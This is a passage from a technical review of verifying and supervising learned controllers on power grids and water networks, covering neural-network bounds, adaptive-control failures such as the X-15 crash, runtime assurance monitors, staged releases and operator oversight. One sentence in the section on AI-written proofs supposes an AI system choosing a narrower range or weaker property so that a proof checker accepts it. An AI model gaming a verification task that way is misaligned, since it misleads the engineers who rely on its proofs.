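| 57 | 100 | 100 s | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 100 | 100 s | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 150 | 300 s | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 250 | 300 s | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

On the 57-bus grid, the version with the penalty also came with a proof that no line would exceed its limit. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty increased the training time from about 20 to 28 hours.

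The fall in the guaranteed limit from 53.0 to 0.35 overstates the improvement in safety, because the penalty probably helped mainly by making the neural network easier to bound. In tests on the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation was 0.01 with ordinary training and 0.05 with the penalty. The true worst case after training with the penalty is between 0.05 and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues found large guaranteed limits even after narrowing the range of demand almost to a single point, which suggests that much of the 0.35 comes from loose bounds. But a utility cannot rely on the true violation being smaller. On a 120-volt supply, 0.35 would mean up to 42 volts outside the permitted range, and Giraud and colleagues accept that this may be too much for widespread use.

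The predicted voltages may also not match customers' actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, with the penalty, the predictions implied loads that differed from the real ones by an average of 15 per cent at each bus. A proof that the predicted voltages stay within a limit is therefore weaker than a proof that the real voltages will. The networks make a single prediction for a steady grid, so these results do not cover stability.

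Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, built a Lyapunov function for transmission grids by summing small neural networks, one for each type of bus, line and pair of buses. The same networks serve grids of any size or layout. Han and colleagues formally verified the function on small grids, starting with 200 layouts of 6 to 15 buses. They checked it only by sampling on grids of 50 buses or more, using 100 million samples for each grid of at least 200 buses. They argue that success on enough small and medium grids makes a rigorous guarantee for the medium ones almost certain. This conclusion is an extrapolation, and the model ignores power losses in the lines.

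Published proofs about learned water controllers are hard to find. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a town's water network, but treats overflow risk as a penalty in the reward, not a fixed limit. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) gives worst-case guarantees for water supply, but derives them from a trusted conventional policy and does not verify the neural network. Water systems should be good candidates for verification because a tank's volume follows a simple equation and decisions are slow. Pumps that are either on or off make verification harder, since ten of them have 1,024 combinations at every step.

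### Limits of the calculation and the model

Finding the exact worst case of a neural network is NP-hard, so a verifier may return "unknown" for a controller that is safe. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, note that no algorithm can decide every question over an unlimited range about a system with sine functions, which appear in the equations of a power grid. Engineers therefore have to choose a bounded range. Very close to the resting point, V and its change are both almost zero and the solver's numerical checks fail, so Hu and colleagues use a separate linear analysis there.

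The work also grows quickly with the number of variables. The network for the 57-bus grid has 84 inputs, the active and reactive demand of 42 loads. Halving the range of each input once would give about 2 × 10²⁵ pieces, so the inputs to split have to be chosen carefully. Methods that use a grid of states become impractical with even fewer variables. In the rover example, Lin and colleagues used 100 points for each of four dimensions, and bounding the neural controller at every grid point took about 30 minutes. At that rate, six dimensions would take about seven months.

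A faster computer does not help when the model leaves out something important. If a slow radio link to the tank makes the readings two hours old, the same controller lets a deviation of 50 centimetres grow into swings of nearly a metre each way that never die out. The stability proof is still correct, but only for a tank with instant readings.

Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the model from recorded data and requiring the proof to hold for every model that fits the data within a stated error. Engineers still have to list in advance every term that might appear in the plant's equations, and the proof does not cover the delay if it is not on the list.

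The software can also differ from the model. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that proofs often treat a network's numbers as exact, while the installed program rounds them, and that a verifier usually checks a translated copy of the network. An extreme example is the evolved aircraft brake that scored well because the computer could not store a very large force, an error that a proof assuming exact arithmetic would miss.

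### Incomplete properties and uncertain sensors

A controller can satisfy a property and still be useless or dangerous. A proof that a tank never overflows would also hold for a controller that never starts the pumps. Adding a minimum water level rules out that controller but still permits one that keeps the tank full of stale water. Engineers wrote nine properties for a neural network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. One is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of all nine is valuable, but it gives no assurance about properties the engineers did not think of.

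Errors in sensor readings weaken the guarantee even when the property is right. If the tank's level sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the level settles within 22.5 centimetres of the target instead of 12.5. Engineers can include this in the proof if they know the largest possible error, but usually they have only a record of past errors. Lin and colleagues proved that a controller steering a taxiing aircraft from camera images keeps it on the runway if the errors stay within bounds that covered 99.68 per cent of those in a test set. If a grid controller took a reading every second with the same distribution of errors, an error would exceed such bounds about once every five minutes. One large error may not cause a failure, because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment, but the guarantee no longer applies. An attacker who forges readings can also make the errors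 as large as they like.

### Contracts between controllers

The two inverters that were stable alone but unstable together show why separate proofs about each controller are not enough. A proof about the whole system would cover their interaction, but it has to include every controller's variables. The property can also be awkward to state. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the standard file format for verification problems can refer to only one neural network at a time, though newer languages allow several.

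Contracts offer a way to divide the work. Each controller guarantees a limit on its own behaviour, provided that its neighbours keep to theirs. Suppose controller A guarantees that its voltage deviation will never exceed 1 per cent plus half of B's largest deviation, and B guarantees the same with respect to A. Substituting B's limit into A's gives

A ≤ 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5A), so A ≤ 2 per cent.

By symmetry, B's deviation is also at most 2 per cent. Engineers can check each guarantee without knowing how the other controller works, and if they replace one controller, they have to recheck only its own guarantee. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.5, the same substitution would give no upper limit. If a controller has several neighbours, its factors for them have to add up to less than one, so with five neighbours the average factor has to be less than 0.2.

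Such conditions can reject many safe designs. Han and colleagues compared two types of condition that engineers can check at each bus separately, using simulated microgrids with 4, 33 and 123 buses. One was derived from passivity, the principle that a device never gives out more energy than it has received. Every combination of settings that passed this condition was stable on all three microgrids, but on the largest, the condition accepted only about 7 per cent of the stable combinations. The other condition, which neural networks had learned on the 123-bus microgrid, accepted about 16 per cent, and every combination it accepted in the tests on the three microgrids was also stable. But only sampled cases support the learned condition. When Han and colleagues removed one bus from the 123-bus network, it remained reliable in 40 of 42 cases.

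A condition learned on the 4-bus microgrid did much worse on the 123-bus microgrid, where only 7 per cent of the combinations it accepted were stable. This is a reason for caution about the same paper's extrapolation from small transmission grids to larger ones, although the training on transmission grids used many more layouts.

The monotone inverter controllers described earlier also work like a contract. Each inverter keeps its response within an agreed shape and steepness, and a theorem about the feeder covers their combined behaviour. In a water network, one zone could guarantee to draw at most 60 cubic metres an hour, and its neighbour could guarantee to supply that amount while the level in its own tank is above three metres. If a power cut stops the neighbour's pumps and the tank falls below that level, the supply guarantee lapses, and so does every proof that relied on it. Contracts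 are therefore least dependable in large emergencies, when they matter most, unless engineers also write them for those conditions.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI systems became able to write long mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check line by line, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote them. This could remove much of the labour from verification. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a gap between proofs about a neural network and proofs about the program that contains it. Vehicle, an existing language, can pass a verified property of the network to a proof checker, but someone still has to prove there that the rest of the program uses the network correctly. AI could write that proof, along with proofs about rounding errors or about contracts among any number of controllers.

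People still have to read what was proved, because an AI system that has to produce some valid proof could choose a narrower range of demand or a weaker property, and the checker would accept the result. The hardest verification problems also remain hard even when proofs take less work to produce, although an AI may find a good Lyapunov function or contract where a standard search fails.

A proof checker has no access to the plant, so it would accept the stability proof for the water tank whether the readings arrived immediately or two hours late. Engineers can find the delay only by measuring it, and they would have to measure it again after replacing the radio. If proofs become cheap, a utility could repeat the proof after each measurement, and most of the remaining cost would be in the measurements.

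## How can a controller that keeps adapting stay within proven limits?

A proof about a controller's rule applies only until the rule changes. Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before grid engineers did, and one of their early adaptive controllers contributed to a fatal accident.

### The record of adaptive control

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller that kept changing its gain, which set how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. As Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller checked its output for oscillations, lowered the gain when they became too large and otherwise raised it. This kept the gain as high as possible at every speed and altitude. Pilots rated this aircraft at least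 as good as the other two.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the loss of the aircraft on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading and about three minutes later was in a spin. It came out of the spin into a dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

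According to NASA (2015), the electrical fault started the accident and the adaptive controller contributed to it. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the oscillations, which the controller was known to tend to produce near its maximum gain. They think Adams would probably have prevented them by switching the controller off when he took manual control. Dydek and colleagues put more blame on the design. They simulated the fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and a modern adaptive controller recovered but the old one did not. Their claim that the modern controller would have flown every X-15 mission safely goes too far, because they designed it for exactly this type of fault.

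*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. It happened on the aircraft's 65th flight. Even 64 flights without a fatal failure would have been compatible with a fatal failure rate of up to 4.6 per cent per flight.

A more general warning came from theory. By 1980, researchers had proved several adaptive schemes stable, on the assumption that engineers knew the structure of the plant. Real plants always have some fast behaviour that the model omits. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that this omission can make the schemes unstable. In the simplest case, the controller changes its gain k at the rate

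dk/dt = γwe,

where e is the difference between the actual and the desired output, w is a measured signal and γ sets the speed of learning. If a steady hum of amplitude a enters the sensor, it appears in both w and e. The product then contains the square of the hum, which is never negative and averages a²/2, so the gain keeps drifting in one direction. Halving the hum makes the drift four times slower but doesn't stop it. Eventually the gain is high enough to excite the fast behaviour missing from the model, and the system becomes unstable.

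In one of their simulations, the output appeared to settle into a small, steady ripple while the gain drifted towards instability, so an operator watching only the output would have seen nothing wrong.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use such schemes only with "safety nets", such as a switch to a stable backup controller. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström suggested switching off adaptation when the data contain too little information, or adding small test signals. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews explanations and remedies for this and other failures. One of these failures applies directly to learned controllers, because a model fitted to data from one controller may be valid only for similar controllers. A large change to the controller that looks good in the model can therefore destabilise the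 plant.

### Several controllers learning at once

When several controllers learn together, each one's data also depend on rules that the others are changing. On the two-inverter feeder described earlier, suppose both inverters use the droop rule with a gain of 3, which is stable. The pair would remain stable if the first inverter alone raised its gain to 5, or if the second alone raised its gain to 4. But if both make these changes on the same night, the pair becomes unstable, and the error grows by about 12 per cent at each step. Each inverter's data supported its own change only while the other's gain stayed at 3.

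Controllers could take turns learning, but this is slow. If 50 controllers each needed a week of data, one round would take almost a year, and customers' demand would have changed by then.

### Proving every update

The most cautious approach is to freeze the installed rule. A copy learns on another computer, and the utility installs a new version only after repeating the proof for it. If verification takes five minutes per controller, verifying 1,000 controllers takes about three and a half days on one computer. A nightly update would need several computers or a way to reuse earlier proofs.

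An earlier proof can cover a new rule if the proof has margin left. The tank controller in the previous section had to keep the water level within a metre of its target. The proof showed that, from any level in that range, the deviation an hour later would be at most 60 centimetres, leaving 40 centimetres to spare. A new rule therefore also keeps the level within a metre if its correction differs from the old one by no more than 40 centimetres at every level in the range. The verifier has to bound only the difference between the two rules, which is often easier than writing a new proof because the parts they share cancel out.

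Engineers have to measure each new rule's difference from the rule they originally proved, not from last week's version. Five weekly changes of 10 centimetres could add up to 50, which exceeds the 40-centimetre margin. The reused proof also covers only the property that had the margin. A new rule that used the full margin could hold the level half a metre from its target on a day without unexpected demand, even though the old rule would have brought it back to the target.

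Freezing also gives up much of the benefit of adaptation. In Dong and Cui's simulations, self-tuning inverters raised their gains the same afternoon that load rose sharply. An inverter waiting for a verified update would have kept its old gain until at least that night.

### Learning only inside a proved range

If engineers prove a whole range of rules safe in advance, the controller can switch between them without a new proof. The two-inverter feeder is stable with any pair of droop gains up to about 3.8. It remains stable even if the gains change at every step, because a single measure of the error shrinks under every permitted pair. Stability under changing gains needs its own proof, since on some plants a controller that alternates between two stable rules is unstable.

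A method called projection holds a gain at the edge of the range when learning would push it further. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps a simple adaptive system bounded for a class of plants that includes the example from Rohrs and colleagues. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, covers linear plants with more variables if sensors can measure all of them. Feeders and water networks often don't meet this condition. "Bounded" means only that the signals don't grow for ever, so a household supply that swung between 80 and 160 volts would still be bounded. Engineers also have to show that the bound is inside the limits the system must meet.

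NASA chose a restricted form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides most of the control, and a simple adaptive part raises the controller's response when the error is large and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA tested the software in 2013 on more than 100 rocket-like trajectories flown by an F/A-18 jet. This is evidence that engineers can make limited adaptation predictable enough for a crewed vehicle, but the method adjusts far less than a neural network does.

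The main drawback of a proved range is that it excludes some good rules. In the earlier example, gains of 5 and 3 are stable together, but the gain of 5 is outside the range.

A more serious weakness is that the range depends on the network. If operators reconnect the feeder through a longer route and this doubles the sensitivities, the limit on the gains falls from 3.8 to 1.9. Two inverters with gains of 3 are stable before the change, but afterwards their error grows by 57 per cent at each step. Both gains are still within their permitted range, but the proof behind that range no longer applies.

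A permanent limit of 1.9 would cover both layouts, but in the normal layout droop control would then remove only about a third of the feeder's main pattern of voltage deviation, compared with half at a gain of 3.8. The control room could instead lower the limits before closing the switch and raise them after the feeder returns to its normal layout. This works for planned switching if every inverter confirms the message. An automatic switch that restores supply after a fault would have to wait for those confirmations, or the inverters would need a safe gain to use whenever they lose contact.

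### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance checks each command before it reaches the equipment, whereas the methods above restrict which rules a controller may use. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller that has been proved safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Jin lists Simplex as one of two typical designs for safe reinforcement learning on power grids, alongside a safety layer that filters the learned controller's commands.

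The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent the failure. Suppose a tank overflows at 1.5 metres above its target level, the inflow can raise the level by at most 30 centimetres an hour, and the inlet valve takes an hour to close. At 1.3 metres above target, the tank could overflow before the valve closes. The recoverable region, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, therefore ends at 1.2 metres. If the monitor decides every ten minutes, the level can rise 5 centimetres between decisions, so the monitor has to switch at 1.15 metres.

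Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive this switching rule automatically for more complicated systems. They use a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Its proof shows that, under the fallback, h cannot fall from positive to negative. For the tank, h could be 1.2 minus the level. At each decision, the monitor estimates h one step ahead from its current value and its rates of change:

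ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + …,

where η is the time between decisions. It then subtracts the largest possible error of this estimate and switches if the result is zero or less. The monitor also switches if the state might leave the range in which the error bound is valid.

This calculation uses only the proposed command, so the complex controller can change its rule at any time without affecting the proof. Runtime assurance is therefore especially suitable for self-adapting controllers.

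Damare and colleagues tested the design on a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid that also had a battery and a diesel generator. The complex controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the fallback was a droop controller. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts, and the monitor made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds. With only the solar inverter connected, the neural network took an average of 67.5 milliseconds to bring the voltage close to its target, and the fallback took 102.3 milliseconds.

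One test measured how early the monitor would switch by replacing the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, 2.3 volts below the limit and about three steps before a violation. A second test searched 100,000 starting states for small input changes that would make the neural network fail. It found between five and eight, depending on the equipment connected, and the monitor prevented a violation in every case.

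The neural network also learned while the fallback was in control. After retraining, the versions that had waited longer before taking back control no longer failed from any of these states. The tests reused the states from the retraining, so they show that the controller can correct known mistakes, but not that it will avoid new ones.

The safety proof applies to a mathematical model that omits noise and the behaviour of the power lines. In a more detailed simulator, the voltage differed from the model's by up to 1.4 volts. This is less than the average switching margin, but the proof doesn't account for the difference.

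Only one inverter in these tests had a learned controller. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2019) covers several inverters, but Damare and colleagues point out that it requires controllers that are already verified. They describe *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) as closer to their own design, but say that its method for deriving switching conditions, though similar to theirs, does not account for the estimate's error and has no proof of correctness.

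### A shield on a transmission grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a safety layer, or "shield", on simulated transmission grids. A two-level controller chose from a short list of switching actions. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if any line would exceed its limit (a line loading of 1). There were 30 runs under normal conditions and 20 with a forced line outage. Each run lasted up to 200 steps.

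| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, normal | Learned, no shield | 164 | 0.92 |
| 14 buses, normal | Learned, with shield | 188 | 0.89 |
| 14 buses, normal | Random commands, with shield | 102 | 0.96 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Learned, no shield | 50 | 1.21 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Learned, with shield | 158 | 1.14 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 0.85 |
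| Larger grid | Learned, no shield | 200 | 0.88 |
| Larger grid | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 0.87 |

The shield helped the ordinary learned controller survive outages for three times as long. But peak loading still averaged 14 per cent above the limit, even though the shield blocked about 24 commands per run. This result contradicts Malik's claim that safety is a "runtime invariant" that doesn't depend on the quality of the learned controller. Loading probably exceeded the limit because the shield replaced blocked commands with no action, which cannot relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. The paper is inconsistent about this, because in another passage Malik describes the shield as searching for a safe alternative.

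The two-level controller did much better after outages, but the shield blocked only about one of its commands every four runs, so most of the improvement came from better commands. On the larger grid, the ordinary learned controller did almost as well without a shield. None of the controllers learned during the tests, so the study leaves open how a shield would work with a control rule that keeps changing.

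### When the fallback causes trouble

Many machines can stop safely when a monitor detects a problem, but a power grid cannot be shut down without harm. In the Iberian blackout, generators that disconnected to protect themselves pushed the voltage higher for those still connected. A water pump can stop safely for only a few hours before the tank runs dry. The fallback therefore has to be a working controller that can handle whatever conditions caused the switch to it.

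A simple fallback may be unable to do this. In the earlier factory example, the inverter halfway along the feeder had to supply reactive power although its own voltage was high. A learned controller that communicates with the far end could do so, but a droop fallback would absorb reactive power instead and leave the far end outside its voltage limit. No state is recoverable under that fallback while the factory runs, so the Simplex proof, which requires a recoverable starting state, doesn't apply. A monitor that followed the switching rule would switch from a learned controller that was keeping voltages within limits to a fallback that couldn't.

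The monitor also needs a correct model. Suppose the voltage at the far end of a feeder is 3 per cent above nominal, and the monitor's model predicts that a proposed command would raise it by another 1.5 per cent. The monitor accepts the command because 4.5 per cent is within the limit. But if operators have just reconnected the feeder, doubling its voltage sensitivities, the command actually raises the voltage by 3 per cent, to 6 per cent above nominal. This error could not occur in Malik's tests because the shield made its predictions with the simulator's own model of the grid. A monitor that shares a faulty sensor with the learned controller has a similar weakness.

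A check that looks only one step ahead can miss slow failures, even with a perfect model. A pump controller might let a tank drain overnight to save money, with every hourly check showing enough water for the next hour. By morning, the pumps may be unable to meet peak demand. A recoverable region prevents this because it includes only states from which the fallback can meet the morning demand. Calculating such a region for a whole network is much harder than simulating the next step, so a shield like Malik's is easier to build, but its guarantee is weaker.

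If many controllers fall back together, the switch is itself a disturbance. Suppose ten inverters at the far end of the example feeder have a droop fallback with a gain of 1. If four switch to it while the others hold their output steady, the system is stable, because the gain times the largest eigenvalue is 0.8. If all ten switch, the product is 2 and the voltage oscillates. Switching can also shift the voltage directly. If each inverter's reactive power changes by 0.01 when it switches, one inverter shifts the voltage at the far end by 0.2 per cent, but ten shift it by 2 per cent, which may be enough to trigger monitors elsewhere on the feeder.

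The controllers are also likely to switch to the fallback at the same time, because one voltage dip reaches all the inverters and their monitors probably use the same threshold. Engineers therefore have to prove that the fallback is safe when every controller uses it at once, which here means a gain below 0.5. They can also give the inverters different thresholds, as Germany did with the 50.2 hertz rule for its solar systems, or make each inverter change its output gradually.

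However, spreading out the switches takes time. In Damare and colleagues' test, the monitor switched only about 9 milliseconds before a violation would have occurred. If a fleet needed two seconds to fall back in stages, its monitors would have to switch much earlier, which would narrow the range of conditions in which the learned controllers could operate.

Returning to the learned rules can cause the same problem. In the microgrid tests, control returned to the neural network after an average of 7 to 19 steps, or less than a tenth of a second. If the learned rules of many inverters had together caused a disturbance, and all the inverters went back to those rules after the same short wait, the fleet could alternate between the two rules indefinitely. Random waiting times would make this less likely.

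### Releasing updates in stages

Proofs and monitors depend on a model of the network, whereas a staged release can reveal errors the model leaves out. A utility gives a new rule to one area, compares it with areas that still have the old rule, and extends the release if nothing goes wrong. Areas can also keep different versions permanently. If ten areas each have 300 megawatts of solar inverters and each runs a different version, a heatwave that triggers a flaw in only one version removes 300 megawatts instead of 3,000.

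This works only if the versions don't share the flaw, and networks trained in the same simulator might share it. One area could therefore keep a simple fixed rule written by engineers, which would also make it possible to measure how much the learned rules improve on it. Customers in that area would have slightly worse voltage or higher losses in normal conditions.

Different versions also interact at the boundaries between areas. Ten versions can form 45 pairs, and a utility would have to check every pair that might interact, including those that interact only when a switch connects two feeders after a fault. Each version also accumulates operating experience more slowly, because it runs in only a tenth of the network.

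A staged release tests a rule only in the weather that occurs during the release. A utility could extend the first stage to a full year to include every season, but it would have to freeze the rule throughout.

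## Can operators supervise a controller they cannot fully inspect?

On most networks, a control-room operator has to decide whether to extend a staged release, pause it or switch the new controllers off. For several reasons, the operator may be unable to predict what the controllers will do.

### Why a controller may be opaque

An operator may be unable to read a controller's rule, usually because the rule was learned. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, trained a neural network that turns five inputs into a power set point for a wind farm. The network has about 68,000 weights, none of which means anything by itself. A learned rule can still be readable. *NEO-Grid* (2025) trains a volt-VAR rule made of straight segments, and four numbers describe it completely. In 20 test scenarios, its average voltage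 deviation was 3.63 per cent and no deviation reached 7 per cent. According to the paper, restricting the rule to this shape sacrifices some control quality.

Adaptation may also change a rule after the operator has read it, even when the rule is simple. The self-adjusting inverter described earlier responded very differently to the same voltage half an hour later. Displaying its current reference voltage would solve the problem, because only that number has changed. But if 1,000 neural networks retrain every night, an operator who spends one minute on each needs nearly 17 hours to review them.

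Finally, because control is distributed, the operator may be able to read every rule and still not foresee what the controllers will do together. The two inverters that were unstable together both followed the rule q = −4.5v, but the operator could not predict the oscillation from that rule alone because the oscillation also depends on the feeder.

A network of self-adapting neural controllers can be opaque in all these ways, and each needs a different remedy. Freezing the rules stops the operator's knowledge from going out of date but doesn't make the rules readable. Even if the operator can read the rules, they still need a model of the network to predict the rules' joint effect.

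### How the backup loses practice

Supervision also depends on the operator's skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, often including emergencies. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Operators lose this skill without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may control the process like an inexperienced one.

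Suppose a control room with five crews deals with 50 overloads a year, or ten per crew. If a new controller handles 49 of them, each crew will face an overload only once in five years on average. That overload will probably be difficult, because the controller could not resolve it.

Operators also need to know what the system is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no such preparation. Operators cannot realistically monitor the system continuously instead, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators therefore need automatic alarms, which can fail silently, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

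Bainbridge wrote about process plants, long before learned grid controllers existed. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) applies the same concern to today's control rooms. Operators now know their part of the grid in depth, but persuasive recommendations could lead them to rely on the assistant and gradually lose that knowledge. Early trials could therefore be misleading, because the first people to supervise a new controller will have learned their skills without it.

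### Experiments with automated advice

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested several kinds of support in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. One group had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. Another had these plus an AI system that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a short list of steps for the situation.

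In two simpler failures, involving the pressure in a tank, the group with AI advice reacted faster and recovered sooner. In one of them, it also made more accurate adjustments and had less harmful outcomes. The third failure set off many alarms and could have overheated the reactor. The group with AI advice acknowledged more alarms, but its outcomes were not significantly better. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

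Filtering out unimportant alarms appeared to help during the flood. The group with filtered alarms made fewer errors than the group with unfiltered alarms, but this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports a related comparison of 47 people, using the same type of plant and failures. Those with AI advice reacted faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But they reported less awareness of the situation and scored lower on overall performance. The final consequences for the plant were about the same. Eye tracking showed that they concentrated more on the AI's suggestions than on the written procedures. These results fit Bainbridge's argument, but scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes cannot measure a loss of skill over years,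 and the participants were students, who have less skill to lose than experienced operators.

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) studied a task closer to grid control, but without human participants. The "operator" is a software module that supervises the controller during training. It simulates each proposed action and intervenes if any voltage would leave the 5 per cent limits. It first tries switching capacitors, then changes the batteries' reactive power and finally their active power. The controller learns from both the rejected action and the correction.

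The researchers then switched the module off and tested the trained controllers on a 13-node feeder, in 50 episodes of 24 decisions each. Their controller kept every voltage within limits, but with little margin, as the largest deviation was 4.89 per cent. Four other methods left between 0.36 and 2.82 per cent of voltages outside the limits. By the calculation used earlier for failure-free trials, 50 episodes without a violation are still compatible with violations in up to 5.8 per cent of episodes.

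The result supports corrective teaching as a training method, but it is not evidence that people can supervise such a controller. The operator was software, which never got tired or out of practice and could try every action in the simulator first.

### Replacing a neural rule with a readable one

If operators can't read a neural network, engineers can train a simpler model to imitate it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 34 works that do this, half of them using decision trees. A decision tree chooses an action through a sequence of simple tests, such as whether a line is connected to a particular busbar.

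In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to choose among 219 switching actions on a simulated 14-bus grid. They recorded its choices when at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, then fitted a decision tree with 100 endpoints to those choices. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because one endpoint covers 89.6 per cent of the samples. If the test states were similar, always choosing that endpoint's action would have matched the network at least 68 per cent of the time.

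The tree nevertheless controlled the grid better than the network it imitated, completing 59 of 100 three-week test episodes, compared with 37 for the network and 3 with no action. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest the tree did better because they had not fully trained the network, which still chose partly at random, while the tree always made the same choice in the same state. In one episode, however, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit.

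The tree explained the network's decisions poorly. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. An operator who used the tree to understand the network would predict the wrong action about one time in five, and would often have the wrong reason for a correct prediction. Engineers can avoid this problem by installing the tree itself as the controller, because operators can then read the rule that is running.

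Bruninx and colleagues also intended their readable model to replace the original. They used data from a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast. When the farm's output differs from its schedule, it pays or receives money depending on whether the difference helps to balance the grid. They copied their neural network into an additive model, which calculates the set point by adding contributions that each depend on only one or two inputs. Engineers can therefore plot each contribution as a curve or a coloured map. The table gives results from simulations covering six months not used in training.

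| Controller | Fit to the neural network's actions (1 is perfect) | Reduction in imbalance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Original | 93% |
| Additive model, without expert changes | 0.61 | 89% |
| Additive model, with expert changes and extra weight on valuable decisions | 0.57 | 82% |
| Decision tree, three levels | 0.45 | 77% |
| Decision tree, two levels | 0.38 | 62% |
| Simple price threshold, common in industry | Not a copy | 54% |

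The final additive model saved 11 percentage points less than the neural network, which left costs nearly three times as high. But it did much better than the price threshold, and because the researchers could read it, they were able to find and fix a flaw. The first version cut the set point further if the farm had already produced less than scheduled. This makes sense if the shortfall is deliberate, but not if the wind is weaker than forecast, so the researchers changed the rule to distinguish between the two cases. Nobody has yet run the model on a real wind farm.

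Readable copies are less useful for controllers that keep adapting, because each update requires a new copy that someone has to read before the update goes into service. The copies also don't show how controllers will behave together. A hundred controllers with readable trees can still interfere with one another, as the two droop rules did.

### Supervision without full inspection

An operator who can't inspect a controller can still know the limits of its authority. For an inverter, these could be a maximum output and a maximum rate of change, which a separate device enforces. The formaldehyde experiment used a similar safeguard for advice. It displayed the neural network's exact recommendation when it fell within a range calculated by a more transparent model, and otherwise displayed the range.

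Some grid tools instead require approval for every action. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) produces recommendations in less than three seconds, checks whether the grid could then withstand another failure, and waits for the operator to confirm. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets them choose. It doesn't yet measure how uncertain its advice is. Individual approval is practical when a control room makes a few decisions an hour. If 1,000 local controllers each act every five minutes, they make 200 decisions a minute, so operators can approve only the limits within which the controllers act.

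Operators also need to know what a controller is likely to do next. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) build small trees that predict a controller's future actions from its present state in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*. Such a tree might predict that a pump will start at four o'clock if the tank level is below six metres and otherwise wait until midnight. An operator who knows that a repair crew will be working on the main at four can then intervene in time. With many controllers, the forecast has to come from simulating them all together, or it will miss their interactions.

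Alarms should depend on physical limits as well as on the controller's own confidence. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, ran a competition in which grid controllers had to warn operators in advance when they had low confidence in their proposed actions. Each warning used part of a limited attention budget, which discouraged unnecessary warnings. But a controller may be confident and wrong, so an independent alarm has to measure the equipment directly.

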